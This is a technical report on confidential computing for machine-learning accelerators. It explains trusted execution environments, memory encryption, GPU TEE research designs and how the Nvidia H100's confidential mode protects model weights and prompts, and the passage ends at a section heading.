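# Trusted execution and encryption for machine-learning accelerators, in the cloud and at the edge

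## What needs protecting when a model runs on someone else's hardware?

Confidential computing means keeping data secret while a processor works on it. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip or system that the hardware isolates so that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter its code and data. A phone-industry standard first described TEEs in 2006. Intel brought them to PC processors in 2015, server processors followed, and Nvidia added a comparable mode to its data-center GPUs with the H100 in 2022.

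Training and tuning a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the model often runs on hardware that someone else owns, such as a rented cloud server, a customer's machine or a phone. The model's owner therefore has a reason to want it protected, and so do its users, whose prompts may contain medical records. Isolation and encryption slow computation and use extra memory, chip area and energy. Many people think data centers can absorb this overhead but smaller devices cannot. Whether they are right depends first on what has to stay secret and from whom.

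### One prompt on a rented server

Suppose a company rents a server with one GPU and runs its own privately tuned version of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with about seven billion parameters. The cloud provider's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual machines, runs underneath. A doctor sends a prompt. Without a TEE, this much is readable along the way:

1. At start-up the server decrypts the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and copies them from the processor's memory into the GPU's memory over PCIe, the bus between the two. At two bytes per weight they come to about 14 GB, and they stay in the GPU's memory in the clear for as long as the service runs.
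2. The prompt crosses the network in encrypted form. The serving software decrypts it in the processor's memory, cuts it into tokens (numbered word fragments) and passes these over the bus.
3. The GPU runs the tokens through the model's layers. Each layer produces activations, intermediate numbers that depend on both the prompt and the weights.
4. For every token the GPU also stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, because later tokens need them. This key-value cache takes about half a megabyte per token in Llama 2 7B, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens leaves half a gigabyte of data derived from it in GPU memory.
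5. The output tokens return to the processor's memory, where software turns them into text and encrypts the text for the journey back.

In a conventional deployment, the infrastructure provider can access anything in host memory, according to *Security Model*, documentation from Cohere, which sells encrypted model hosting. *SpliTEE* (2026), which proposes dividing a model between a TEE and an ordinary GPU, treats everything the GPU receives or computes as visible to the provider. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes an attack named LeftoverLocals, which recovered data left in a GPU's local memory and used it to reconstruct a language model's responses. Protecting only the prompt's text would therefore achieve little. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, lists activations, the key-value cache and the weights as data that needs encryption whenever it crosses the bus.

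### Why disk and network encryption stop short

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the industry body that promotes the field, distinguishes data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use. Disk encryption protects data at rest, and protocols such as TLS protect data in transit. Both protections end when a program needs the actual values. Matrix multiplication uses the actual weights and inputs to compute the actual outputs, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats full access to all three as a requirement of inference (running a trained model).

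Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers, would remove that requirement. *Confidential computing* (2025), a brief from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls it the likely long-term solution but still too inefficient for general use. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times and reports that a network that recognizes handwritten digits takes minutes to run. The paper adds that homomorphic encryption does not protect the computation against tampering. The remaining practical option is to decrypt the data only inside hardware that outsiders cannot look into.

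### Who might attack, and who wants protection from whom

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, separates attackers by what they control. Another tenant on the same machine controls only its own virtual machine and must find a way to escape it or a leak that exposes other tenants' data. A malicious administrator, or an outsider who breaks into the hypervisor, controls the host and can change a workload before it starts or read its memory while it runs. Someone with physical access can read and rewrite the memory chips and tap the wires between components. The manufacturer or one of its suppliers might copy the secret keys inside the chip. With a phone or an on-site machine, the device's owner is both the administrator and the person with physical access.

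The model's owner wants to keep the weights and architecture from the hardware's operator and from users. The user wants to keep prompts and answers from the operator and, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, from the model's owner. The operator wants to show both of them that it cannot see their data. A system may protect the prompts but leave the weights exposed, or the reverse.

How hostile the operator is matters a great deal. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a design for private cloud inference, assumes an "honest-but-curious" cloud, which follows the protocol but studies whatever it can see, on the grounds that a provider caught tampering would lose its customers. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. The Swiss agency, by contrast, calls many of the known attacks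 theoretical and sees no technical reason to avoid the technology. Both agencies agree that the protection is worth having as an extra layer. ANSSI's warning deserves more weight for a model worth stealing, since its owner has to expect targeted attacks.

TEEs do not protect against every threat. An operator can switch the machine off, so TEEs do not guarantee availability. They also do not stop a user from copying a model's behavior by asking it many questions. Most commercial designs exclude side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or patterns of memory access. It is less clear which physical attacks TEEs should cover. The Confidential Computing Consortium considers monitoring memory wires a basic attack that TEEs should address, whereas AMD's white paper on its server technology (2020) treats attacks that manipulate the memory bus while a virtual machine is running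 as out of scope.

### What a TEE guarantees

A TEE has three properties. Confidentiality means that software and people outside it cannot read the data inside. Integrity means that they cannot change the data or code without detection. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement that identifies the device and the software running on it to a remote party. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists data integrity and code integrity separately and treats attestation as an optional feature of a TEE, but its definition of confidential computing requires an attested TEE. That requirement is reasonable for a rented machine, because without attestation the customer has only the provider's word that the protection is on.

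Attestation begins when the remote party sends a random challenge. The hardware produces a report containing the challenge, hashes (short fingerprints) of the software it has loaded, and the chip's identity and firmware version, then signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The remote party checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and confirms that the report contains its own challenge, which rules out an old report. The model owner's key server releases the key to the weights only after these checks pass, encrypted so that only the attested TEE can decrypt it.

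The result is only as good as the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must all behave correctly for the protection to hold. ANSSI notes that cloud providers often supply the first code to run in a protected virtual machine and do not always let customers inspect it. The signature may then be valid even though it covers some software that the customer has not been able to inspect.

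### SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and TrustZone

Intel SGX protects part of a single program in a region of encrypted memory called an enclave. The operating system stays outside the enclave and is untrusted, which keeps the trusted computing base small. However, programmers must split their application in two or run it on a special compatibility layer, and SGX does not support GPUs.

With Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine and hides it from the host and the hypervisor. Existing applications run in this confidential virtual machine without changes, but the customer now has to trust an entire guest operating system. In TDX, an Intel software module runs in a reserved processor mode between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, and assigns each machine its own memory key. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski,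 Moghimi and colleagues (2026) counted 34,862 lines of code added to this module since its first version and found five vulnerabilities in it, one of which let a hypervisor fully compromise a protected machine. Intel fixed all five before publication.

SEV-SNP also gives each virtual machine its own key, which encryption engines in the memory controllers apply to all data passing to and from memory. As *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* explains, SEV-SNP adds a table that records the owner of every 4 KB page of memory. If the hypervisor tries to write to a page that belongs to a protected virtual machine, the processor blocks the write.

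Arm TrustZone, common in phones and boards, divides a device into a secure world and a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system. Arm supplies the hardware and leaves the secure world's software to others. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of TEE designs, found no attestation mechanism specified for TrustZone, and ANSSI does not count it as confidential computing for that reason.

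### Encrypting memory, and the problem of old data

Access rules inside a chip can keep one program from accessing another's data, but they do not stop someone from probing the wires to a memory chip, where only cryptography helps.

The usual building block is AES, a cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. In counter-mode encryption the chip does not put the data itself through AES. It scrambles an input that must never repeat, typically the memory address together with a version number that rises at each write, and combines the result with the data by exclusive-or (⊕), which flips a data bit wherever the other string has a 1:

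ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(key; address, version)

The chip can compute the AES part of the encryption while the data is still on its way from memory, which hides much of the delay. If the version number did not increase between writes, two ciphertexts from the same address would reveal where the two pieces of data differ. SEV has no such version number, and AMD warns that the same data at the same location always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value returns to an earlier state.

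Encryption alone does not reveal tampering. In counter mode, an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. A message authentication code (MAC) lets the chip detect such changes. It is a short tag that the chip computes from the ciphertext with a secret key, stores beside the data, and checks at every read. Authenticated encryption combines encryption with a MAC, and the usual choice in this setting is AES-GCM, which pairs counter mode with a tag.

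A tag check does not stop a replay attack, in which an attacker restores old ciphertext along with its tag. Suppose a protected program uses one memory block to store the number of answers a customer may still request. On Monday the number is 100, and an attacker at the memory bus copies the block's ciphertext and tag. By Friday the number has fallen to 3. The attacker then writes Monday's ciphertext and tag back to the same address. The check succeeds because the tag is genuine, and the program reads 100 again.

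Including a version number in the tag prevents this replay. Monday's tag belongs to version 1, but the current version is 98, so the check fails. The chip must also keep the version numbers where the attacker cannot roll them back. On-chip storage is scarce, so many designs put the numbers in ordinary memory under a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes in which only the top hash has to stay on the chip. Schneider and colleagues note that tags and trees take up storage, add delay and reduce throughput. SEV-SNP avoids the tree and its overhead because its ownership table already stops the hypervisor from writing the old block back, but the table does not stop an attacker at the memory bus from doing so.

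### Prefill, decode and batching

The overhead of memory protection for a language model depends on how the model uses memory. In the first phase of answering, prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the weights.

An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so reading the 14 GB model's weights once takes about 4.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, roughly two operations per weight, would take about 14 microseconds at the chip's peak rate. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of decode, and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, arithmetic is the limit instead, because a single reading of the weights serves all the tokens while the arithmetic grows to over 14 milliseconds.

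Batching gives decode some of that efficiency. The server handles several users' requests in one pass, so each reading of the weights yields a token for every user. Chrapek and colleagues note that a larger batch raises total output but makes each user wait longer per token. Batching does not reduce reads of the key-value cache, since each user has a separate one. Encryption that slows memory should therefore slow decode more than prefill, and small batches more than large ones, though long conversations complicate this.

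### Cloud and edge

The cloud is data-center hardware that an operator runs and rents to others. An edge device runs a model where people use it, outside a data center. Edge devices range from microcontrollers with a few hundred kilobytes of memory to phones, cars, and on-site machines that may contain the same processors and GPUs as a cloud server. According to ANSSI, manufacturers now include confidential-computing extensions only in server chips, although Intel once sold consumer chips with SGX. An on-site server in a hospital can therefore have protections that a phone lacks.

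The threats also change along this range. On a personal phone, the user already has the prompt they wrote, and the model's owner needs protection from the user. The user can take as long as they like to open the case and attach a probe, because the phone is outside the physical security of a data center.

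## How can a trusted boundary be extended from a processor to an accelerator?

A processor's TEE covers only the processor package and the memory it encrypts. The GPU is outside this boundary, connected by a PCIe link that someone with physical access can tap, and it needs plaintext to compute on. It also receives commands from a driver, the operating-system component that allocates GPU memory and submits work. Running an application in a TEE does little to protect its data on the GPU if a driver outside the TEE can still access that data.

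On an ordinary GPU, the driver's power comes mainly from writing the page tables, which translate the addresses a GPU program uses into locations in GPU memory. Volos, Vaswani and Bruno explain in *Graviton* (2018) that a compromised driver can map a victim's memory page into an attacker's address space, where the attacker's GPU program can read it. The driver can also copy inputs on their way to the GPU or change which program a command starts. Drivers are too large to inspect with much confidence. In *Honeycomb* (2023), Mai, Zhao and colleagues counted about 608,000 lines in the parts of AMD's Linux driver that a single card needs, and found five security bugs in the driver.

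Designers can extend the boundary by changing the GPU, by changing the processor and the link, or by changing only software. Researchers have tried all three, but the designs described here all leave data in plaintext in the accelerator's own memory. Volos and colleagues argue that encrypting GPU memory under a Merkle tree would use too much bandwidth and capacity. They also consider it unnecessary for on-package memory, because the wires between chip and memory run through silicon and are extremely hard to probe. The argument about probing does not cover cards with external memory, such as the Nvidia GTX Titan Black used to test Graviton and the AMD RX 6900 XT used to test Honeycomb.

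### Changing the GPU's command processor

Graviton moves control of the page tables from the driver to the command processor, the part of the GPU that receives commands and passes them to the compute and copy engines. The driver still chooses where in memory to put things, but it must request each page-table entry from the command processor. Much as in SEV-SNP, the command processor keeps a table of the owner of each 4 KB page and rejects any request to map a page that belongs to a different owner. The table takes 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory, about 0.2%.

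The application runs in a processor TEE together with the GPU runtime, a library that turns the application's calls into GPU commands. To multiply two matrices, they go through these steps:

1. **Context creation.** The runtime asks for a secure context, a set of GPU resources that only the holder of a particular key can use. The driver passes on the request with the runtime's public key, and the command processor generates a fresh secret key for the context's commands.
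2. **Key exchange.** The command processor encrypts the secret key with the runtime's public key. It signs a report that contains the result, the firmware version and whether debugging is on. The runtime checks the signature, which traces back to a secret that the manufacturer burned into the GPU, and decrypts the key. The driver carries all these messages but cannot decrypt the key.
3. **Memory allocation.** The driver proposes free pages. The command processor maps them and returns a summary with a MAC, from which the runtime confirms that the host cannot access the pages.
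4. **Code and data transfer.** The runtime copies a small decryption program to the GPU in the clear, then has the command processor hash it to make sure that nobody altered it. It encrypts the matrices and leaves the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, unprotected staging memory on the host. The GPU copies the ciphertext in, and the decryption program checks the tag and decrypts the data in place. The code for the multiplication travels the same way.
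5. **Execution.** The runtime sends an encrypted kernel submission, the command that starts a piece of work on the GPU. A counter in the encryption exposes any attempt to drop, repeat or reorder commands.
6. **Return of results.** The result goes back through the bounce buffer in encrypted form. The runtime then clears the GPU pages and authorizes the driver, with another MAC, to reuse them.

Nobody had built a GPU with these features, and the command processors of existing GPUs were not programmable. Volos and colleagues therefore emulated the new commands on a GTX Titan Black, which interrupted the host whenever it reached one. They report overheads of 17% to 33%. The 17% is for a small image-recognition network and assumes a hypothetical hardware engine for decrypting commands. In the emulation itself, the same benchmark ran 73% slower during start-up, 57% slower in testing and 53% slower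 in training. Most of the slowdown in testing and training came from authenticating commands, because the network submits many short kernels and each secure submission took 9.2 microseconds. An option-pricing program with one long kernel per batch avoided that delay but still had an overall overhead of 26%. Apart from the time spent copying encrypted data, this overhead came mainly from setting up the context and loading code.

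Bulk encryption was also slow. Copying 64 MB took 177 milliseconds instead of 11 because the GPU had no AES instructions and the processor had none for the hash function. The 17% figure should therefore count as an estimate for a chip that did not exist.

The design does not protect against side channels, and encrypted commands still reveal when each piece of work starts and ends. *Telekine*, by Hunt, Jia and colleagues, demonstrates an attack that exploits this timing.

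### Changing the route to the GPU

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents HIX, a design that changes the processor but not the GPU. HIX moves the critical parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an SGX enclave. Two hardware changes make this enclave the only way to reach the GPU. The processor's memory management unit checks every new address translation for the GPU's control region and blocks it unless the request comes from the enclave. The PCIe root complex, which connects the processor to its devices, freezes the routing settings so that the operating system cannot divert the traffic. If an attacker kills the enclave, the GPU stays locked until the machine restarts.

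The application encrypts its data once, under a key it shares with the driver's enclave and the GPU. The ciphertext goes straight into GPU memory, where a GPU program decrypts it.

Jang and colleagues emulated the modified processor and attached a real Nvidia GTX 580 GPU. Nine programs from the Rodinia benchmark suite took 26.8% longer on average than with the same open-source driver and no protection. One of them, a path-finding program that moved 256 MB to the GPU and did little computation on that data, took 154% longer. Multiplying large matrices took about 6% longer than without protection, while adding them took more than twice as long as without it, because addition does little arithmetic for each number transferred.

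Unlike Graviton, HIX could protect other PCIe accelerators without any change to them, but it does not defend against someone who taps the GPU's memory or injects packets into the PCIe link. Graviton encrypts and authenticates commands, so it is the stronger design against an operator who physically probes the hardware.

### Changing only software

A GPU without a built-in secret cannot sign an attestation report. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) instead checks the GPU by timing its response to a random challenge, which a verifier sends from an SGX enclave. A program on the GPU uses every compute unit to calculate a checksum over its own code, in an order that depends on the challenge. If an attacker has altered the program, it must do extra work to produce the right checksum, so its answer arrives late. If the answer is correct and on time, the verifier and the GPU agree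 on a key, and the checking program hashes the user's code and starts it directly.

On an Nvidia A100, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the verifier's deadline was 0.4964 seconds. Adding one instruction that did nothing raised the minimum time to 0.4966 seconds, so even the fastest run missed the deadline. After the check, a matrix multiplication ran at essentially its normal speed.

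That narrow success came from a version with a known vulnerability that lets an attacker run an altered program while computing the checksum over an intact copy elsewhere in memory. A version that rewrites its own instructions as it runs fixes this, but it reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, which leaves idle time for an attacker to use. Another variant regained full speed, but the processor then needed 8 to 39 minutes to compute the correct checksum. SAGE also keeps the GPU driver and runtime in its trusted computing base, so it does not solve the problem that Graviton and HIX set out to solve.

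Honeycomb removes the driver from the trusted computing base without changing the GPU. A validator reads the binary code of each GPU program before it runs and determines which addresses it can access. Suppose a program starts 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one 4-byte number at its own position in an array. The writes cover 128 × 256 × 4 = 131,072 bytes, so the program is safe if the array starts at least that far below the end of the region it may write to. The validator proves this once, and at each launch a monitor only compares the array's actual starting address with the limit. Some programs read an address from memory and then write to it. The validator cannot determine that address in advance, so the programmer has to add a check that runs every time.

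One monitor runs inside the application's confidential virtual machine. Another runs beneath the GPU driver, in a separate virtual machine, and stops the driver from mapping one application's private page into another's address space. Mai and colleagues report about 83,000 lines of trusted code, one-eighteenth as much as in an ordinary Linux system. Because every program on the GPU has passed validation, two applications that distrust each other can exchange plaintext inside GPU memory, up to 529 times faster than through an encrypted buffer on the host.

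With Honeycomb on the RX 6900 XT, 23 applications took between 0.89 and 1.27 times as long as with the standard AMD software. The language model BERT slowed by 2%, and training a small GPT model did not slow measurably. These figures somewhat understate the slowdown from the protection itself, because Honeycomb also uses a simpler driver that is usually faster. Encrypted transfers alone slowed a graph-search program by 42%, but its total running time stayed within the reported range.

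Honeycomb's security also depends on a trusted path between the processor and the GPU, which requires either newer features in the processor and the link or a server that detects tampering. The prototype ran the driver and its monitor in a virtual machine without SEV-SNP, so a hostile host could have altered the monitor.

### Building the protection into the chip

Two of Graviton's designers later worked with Graphcore, a British AI chip maker, and could implement their ideas in silicon. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX).

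Graphcore's chip, the IPU, is unusually well suited to extending the trusted boundary. Its 1,472 cores each have their own on-chip memory, about 900 MB in total. The compiler fixes in advance what every core does and when it transfers data, so no driver has to manage memory while the program runs. The host processor therefore needs no TEE. A separate security chip on the board controls the protected mode, and AES-GCM engines on the IPU encrypt PCIe traffic at the link's full speed. The additions take up less than 1% of the IPU.

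A model developer and several data owners can train a model together as follows:

1. **Preparation.** The developer compiles the training program on a trusted machine and encrypts it together with the initial weights. The data owners encrypt their data. All of them upload the ciphertext to the untrusted server, along with public values for a key exchange.
2. **Context creation.** At the host's request, the security chip switches the IPU into protected mode, which shuts the host out of its memory and settings. It clears the IPU's memory and signs a report on the IPU's settings and the planned job.
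3. **Key exchange.** Each party checks the report, derives a shared secret with the security chip, and uses it to send the decryption keys. The parties can then go offline.
4. **Code and data transfer.** The security chip loads the keys into the encryption engines and places a small loader on every core. The loaders fetch the encrypted program from the host in blocks of up to 1 KB, and the engines decrypt the blocks and check their tags. Each block carries a unique number, which the loader compares with the one it expects, so the host cannot replay or reorder blocks.
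5. **Execution.** The cores fetch training data in the same way and compute on plaintext within the chip. Any checkpoints leave the chip encrypted.
6. **Return of results.** The IPU encrypts the trained model under a key that only the agreed recipients can obtain. The security chip then clears the memory, disables the keys and resets the IPU.

The measurements were made on a physical 7-nanometer chip, on a development board that ran at reduced speed. The overhead below 5% given in the paper's summary holds only for the largest of three image-recognition networks, which took 1,123 seconds to train instead of 1,089. For the smallest network, the overhead in training throughput was 58%. Vaswani and colleagues attribute nearly all of it to prototype firmware that was slow to load keys, and only 1.3% of it to encrypted transfers. Their explanation is plausible, since a fixed delay takes up a larger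 share of a short job, but they did not test improved firmware.

The prototype left the links between IPUs and the link from the security chip unencrypted, so someone with a probe could have read the keys on the board. The prototype ran on a single IPU and supported only training. The design also leaves power use and the timing of host traffic observable, but each job has the whole IPU to itself, and other tenants cannot spy on its memory accesses.

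### From prototypes to products

ITX remained experimental. According to Vaswani and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 shares its core principles: a hardware root of trust in the GPU package signs attestation reports and isolates the GPU as a whole, and on-package memory is trusted. However, Nvidia's driver performs attestation and sets up the encrypted channel, so it has to run inside a confidential virtual machine. The H100 combines a modified GPU, as in Graviton, with a driver inside the processor's TEE, as in HIX. It does not adopt Graviton's more ambitious aim of removing the need to trust the driver. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a survey by Wang and Oswald (2024), found that most research designs had built on TEEs that isolate a single program, such as SGX. Nvidia's design instead relies on confidential virtual machines, which are easier to adopt but have a larger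 trusted computing base.

Four years passed between Graviton and the H100. Outside researchers could not add functions to a GPU's command processor or to Intel's memory management unit, and only a manufacturer can give each chip a secret and certify the matching key. In *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, Wu, Tian and Kim conclude that current systems cannot adopt such designs because they require modified hardware. SAGE needs no new hardware, but it still depended on the manufacturer. Ivanov and colleagues had to reconstruct Nvidia's instruction format because the company publishes so little about it, and their self-rewriting checksum was slow because the A100 has no instruction for clearing its instruction cache.

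## How does a confidential GPU protect weights and prompts from start-up to answer?

Nvidia has published overviews of the H100's confidential mode and patents on it, but no full specification, and most of the firmware and software involved is closed. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. They added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, intercepted the encryption calls that the closed parts made, and compared the results with the patents. They could observe messages between the CPU and the GPU but not the work inside the GPU, so they based their description of the keys and most of the transfers on observation but partly inferred which security processor does what.

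The company from the earlier example still serves its tuned Llama 2 7B from a rented machine, but the machine now has a processor with TDX or SEV-SNP and an H100 that supports confidential mode. The company's serving software and Nvidia's driver run in a confidential virtual machine, and the hypervisor assigns the whole GPU to that virtual machine. The weights are encrypted on disk, and the provider does not have the key.

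### Starting the GPU

The untrusted provider turns confidential mode on. According to Nvidia, the host sets a persistent flag and resets the GPU. Firmware on the GPU then clears the GPU's memory, sets up a firewall against outside access, and only then opens the PCIe connection. The provider can safely control the mode because a change takes effect only at a reset, which clears the memory, and because the attestation report shows the customer which mode is on. The report also shows whether the GPU is in developer mode, which follows the same steps with the protections off so that programmers can measure performance. In confidential mode, the GPU disables its performance counters because an attacker could use them as a side channel.

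Three small processors inside the GPU handle its security: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). They start in a fixed order:

1. The FSP starts from code fixed in the chip, which checks Nvidia's signature on the rest of the FSP's firmware. Some boards carry a separate security chip that checks the same firmware first.
2. The driver puts the GSP's firmware in ordinary, unprotected memory and sends the FSP its location, hashes and signatures. The FSP copies the first part into the GPU and verifies it.
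3. This first part loads and verifies a much larger program, the resource manager, which runs the GPU from then on.
4. The GSP starts SEC2.

The order comes from an Nvidia engineer's post on the company's developer forum. Gu and colleagues could confirm the driver's side of steps 2 and 3, but not the handover to SEC2, which happens inside the chip. Nvidia's accounts also conflict. According to a company talk, the FSP switches on confidential mode and produces attestation reports, whereas according to the patents, SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is true for a customer, who has to trust both anyway, but an auditor would need to know which firmware to examine.

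### Creating the session keys

The driver and the GPU next need keys that the hypervisor does not have. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets two components authenticate each other and set up encrypted communication. The driver, inside the confidential virtual machine, opens the session, and the GSP responds. They agree on a master secret and derive every other key from it.

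Gu and colleagues found 44 derived keys in the driver's code. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic to SEC2, and the other 32 belong to the copy engines, which move data into and out of GPU memory. The H100 has eight logical copy engines, each with separate keys for the two directions of transfer and for two levels of software privilege (8 × 2 × 2 = 32). Because the two directions use different keys, an attacker cannot pass off ciphertext from one as traffic in the other. Each channel also keeps a counter that changes the encryption of every message, so an old message fails its tag check if resent.

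The keys last only as long as the session. If the driver shuts down, they disappear, and the GPU will not open a new session until a reset has erased its memory. Another driver therefore cannot take over a GPU that still holds the company's weights.

### Does the H100 encrypt its memory?

The host can normally read and write a GPU's control registers and memory through address windows on the PCIe bus. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues read the H100's 16 MB register window from the host, covering about 4.2 million four-byte locations. With the mode off, 7.94% of the locations returned a non-zero value, compared with 1,042 locations (0.02%) with it on. Nvidia has not documented what these registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why they have to stay open.

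The firewall also blocks the host from the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. The weights, activations and key-value cache belong there. Once a compute engine has accessed this region, the hardware stops it from accessing any memory outside it. Copy engines may write outside the region, but their hardware encrypts any data that leaves.

Nvidia adapted this arrangement from copy protection for films. Its GPUs already stored decoded video in a memory region from which only the display hardware could send data out. Engineers tried a similar region for computation on Ampere, the GPU generation before the H100. It kept data secret but could not hide the program or detect tampering with the data or the program, so the H100 needed new hardware.

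Public descriptions differ on whether data inside the region is encrypted. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* refers to "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor, Blackwell. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, also describes hardware that encrypts a workload's memory. In its technical description of the H100, however, Nvidia states that the compute engines run plaintext code on plaintext data and that the GPU's high-bandwidth memory "is not encrypted". Gu and colleagues also describe plaintext in GPU memory.

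In an H100 system, the CPU encrypts the confidential virtual machine's memory and the GPU's copy engines encrypt data that leaves the GPU, but only access controls protect data in GPU memory. Looser descriptions don't distinguish between these protections. Nvidia's current product page says that the newer Rubin generation "protects" GPU memory, which could mean either encryption or access control.

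Access controls are a reasonable choice here because the H100's memory is on-package, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the connections. Volos and colleagues had already judged encryption unnecessary for on-package memory. Gu and colleagues judge that opening the package would carry a high risk of destroying the chip, and Nvidia's threat model excludes such an attack. Nvidia claims only that the memory is secure against "everyday physical attack tools". Without memory encryption, the GPU keeps its full memory bandwidth, on which decode speed depends.

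### Attesting the processor and the GPU together

Before the company releases the key to its weights, it needs evidence about both the GPU and the processor. A report from the GPU can prove that a genuine H100 is in confidential mode, but the provider might still control the driver that holds the session keys. The processor's report can prove that the right software is running in a confidential virtual machine, but it doesn't show whether the attached GPU has its protections on.

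Nvidia burns a secret into each chip. The GPU combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. A report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component or setting. Hashing the GPU's entire state would be impractical, so Nvidia chose the firmware, settings and registers that matter most for security.

A program called a verifier checks the report, either inside the confidential virtual machine or at a remote service that Nvidia runs. It first follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate. The driver supplies three of the five, including the root, but it could have been tampered with, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root. It then checks with another Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. Finally, it compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes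 for each version of the driver and of the GPU's boot firmware.

The release of the weights' key then goes as follows in Nvidia's design for confidential containers, which run each group of application containers in its own small virtual machine:

1. An agent inside the virtual machine contacts a key server outside it.
2. The agent collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to the key server.
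3. The key server passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with the approved measurements. This service can leave the GPU's part to Nvidia and the processor's part to Intel.
4. If the evidence passes, the agent receives a token and uses it to ask for the key.
5. The key server sends the key into the virtual machine, where the software decrypts the weights in protected memory.

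The virtual machine must also mark the GPU as ready before any program can use it. The key server matters more to the model's owner, because it is outside the rented machine and the provider cannot bypass it. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, these checks typically happen once, at start-up, and do not delay individual requests.

The procedure depends on Nvidia, which burns the secret into the GPU, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. Attestation can detect firmware that a cloud provider has changed, but not a flaw in firmware that Nvidia has signed. A customer without an internet connection can check reports locally, though the information about revoked certificates may be out of date. Nvidia warns that attestation identifies the application but does not remove vulnerabilities from it.

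### Sending the weights, the prompt and the commands

The serving software now has the 14 GB of weights in the confidential virtual machine's private memory. The processor blocks the GPU from reading that memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks the tags and decrypts the weights into the protected region. Nvidia measured about 4 GB per second for such transfers when it introduced the mode. At that rate, loading the weights takes 3.5 seconds. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running code on its GPUs, mostly need no changes because the driver and firmware handle these steps.

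The doctor's prompt takes the same route. Her encrypted network connection must end inside the confidential virtual machine, because otherwise the provider could read the prompt before it arrived. The prompt's 1,024 tokens take up only 4 KB at four bytes each, and the driver encrypts them and sends them through a bounce buffer. The GPU computes half a gigabyte of key-value cache from these tokens. The cache stays in the protected region unless the serving software moves some of it to the processor's memory to make room, in which case that part crosses the bus encrypted.

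Commands also need protection, because an ordinary driver writes a program's arguments and launch settings to the GPU in plaintext, which could reveal what the model is doing or let an attacker change it. Gu and colleagues could follow encrypted commands closely in one part of the driver, which manages memory shared by the processor and the GPU. At start-up, SEC2 checks signed instructions and uses them to set up 16 channels for launching work. Each channel alternates between a fixed step that decrypts the next command into protected memory and a step that runs it. The channels' command queues are also in protected memory, where the host cannot rearrange them.

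There is less evidence about how the system protects the kernel submissions that run a language model, because they go through CUDA's closed driver. Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's encryption calls and saw it request keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They infer that program code and large data go through the copy engines, and that arguments and launch settings go through a security processor such as SEC2, which checks and decrypts them just before the work starts. Nvidia states that command buffers and GPU programs are encrypted and signed before they cross the bus, but how the driver does this is still an open question. The host can still read some queue pointers and completion signals elsewhere in the system, which matters for the attacks discussed later.

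### Returning the answer

As the GPU produces each token, a copy engine encrypts the result and writes it to a bounce buffer, along with an encrypted signal that the work is done. The copy engine does this because SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but cannot encrypt. The driver copies the result into private memory, checks its tag and decrypts it. The serving software then sends the text back over the doctor's encrypted connection. The provider can see that a request came in, roughly how long it took and how much data moved, but it cannot see the words.

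When the company gives up the server, the host resets the GPU, which deletes the session keys and clears its memory before the next customer can access it. The driver can also have SEC2 erase individual memory pages as programs free them. The driver signs these erase commands so that the host cannot change them unnoticed.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

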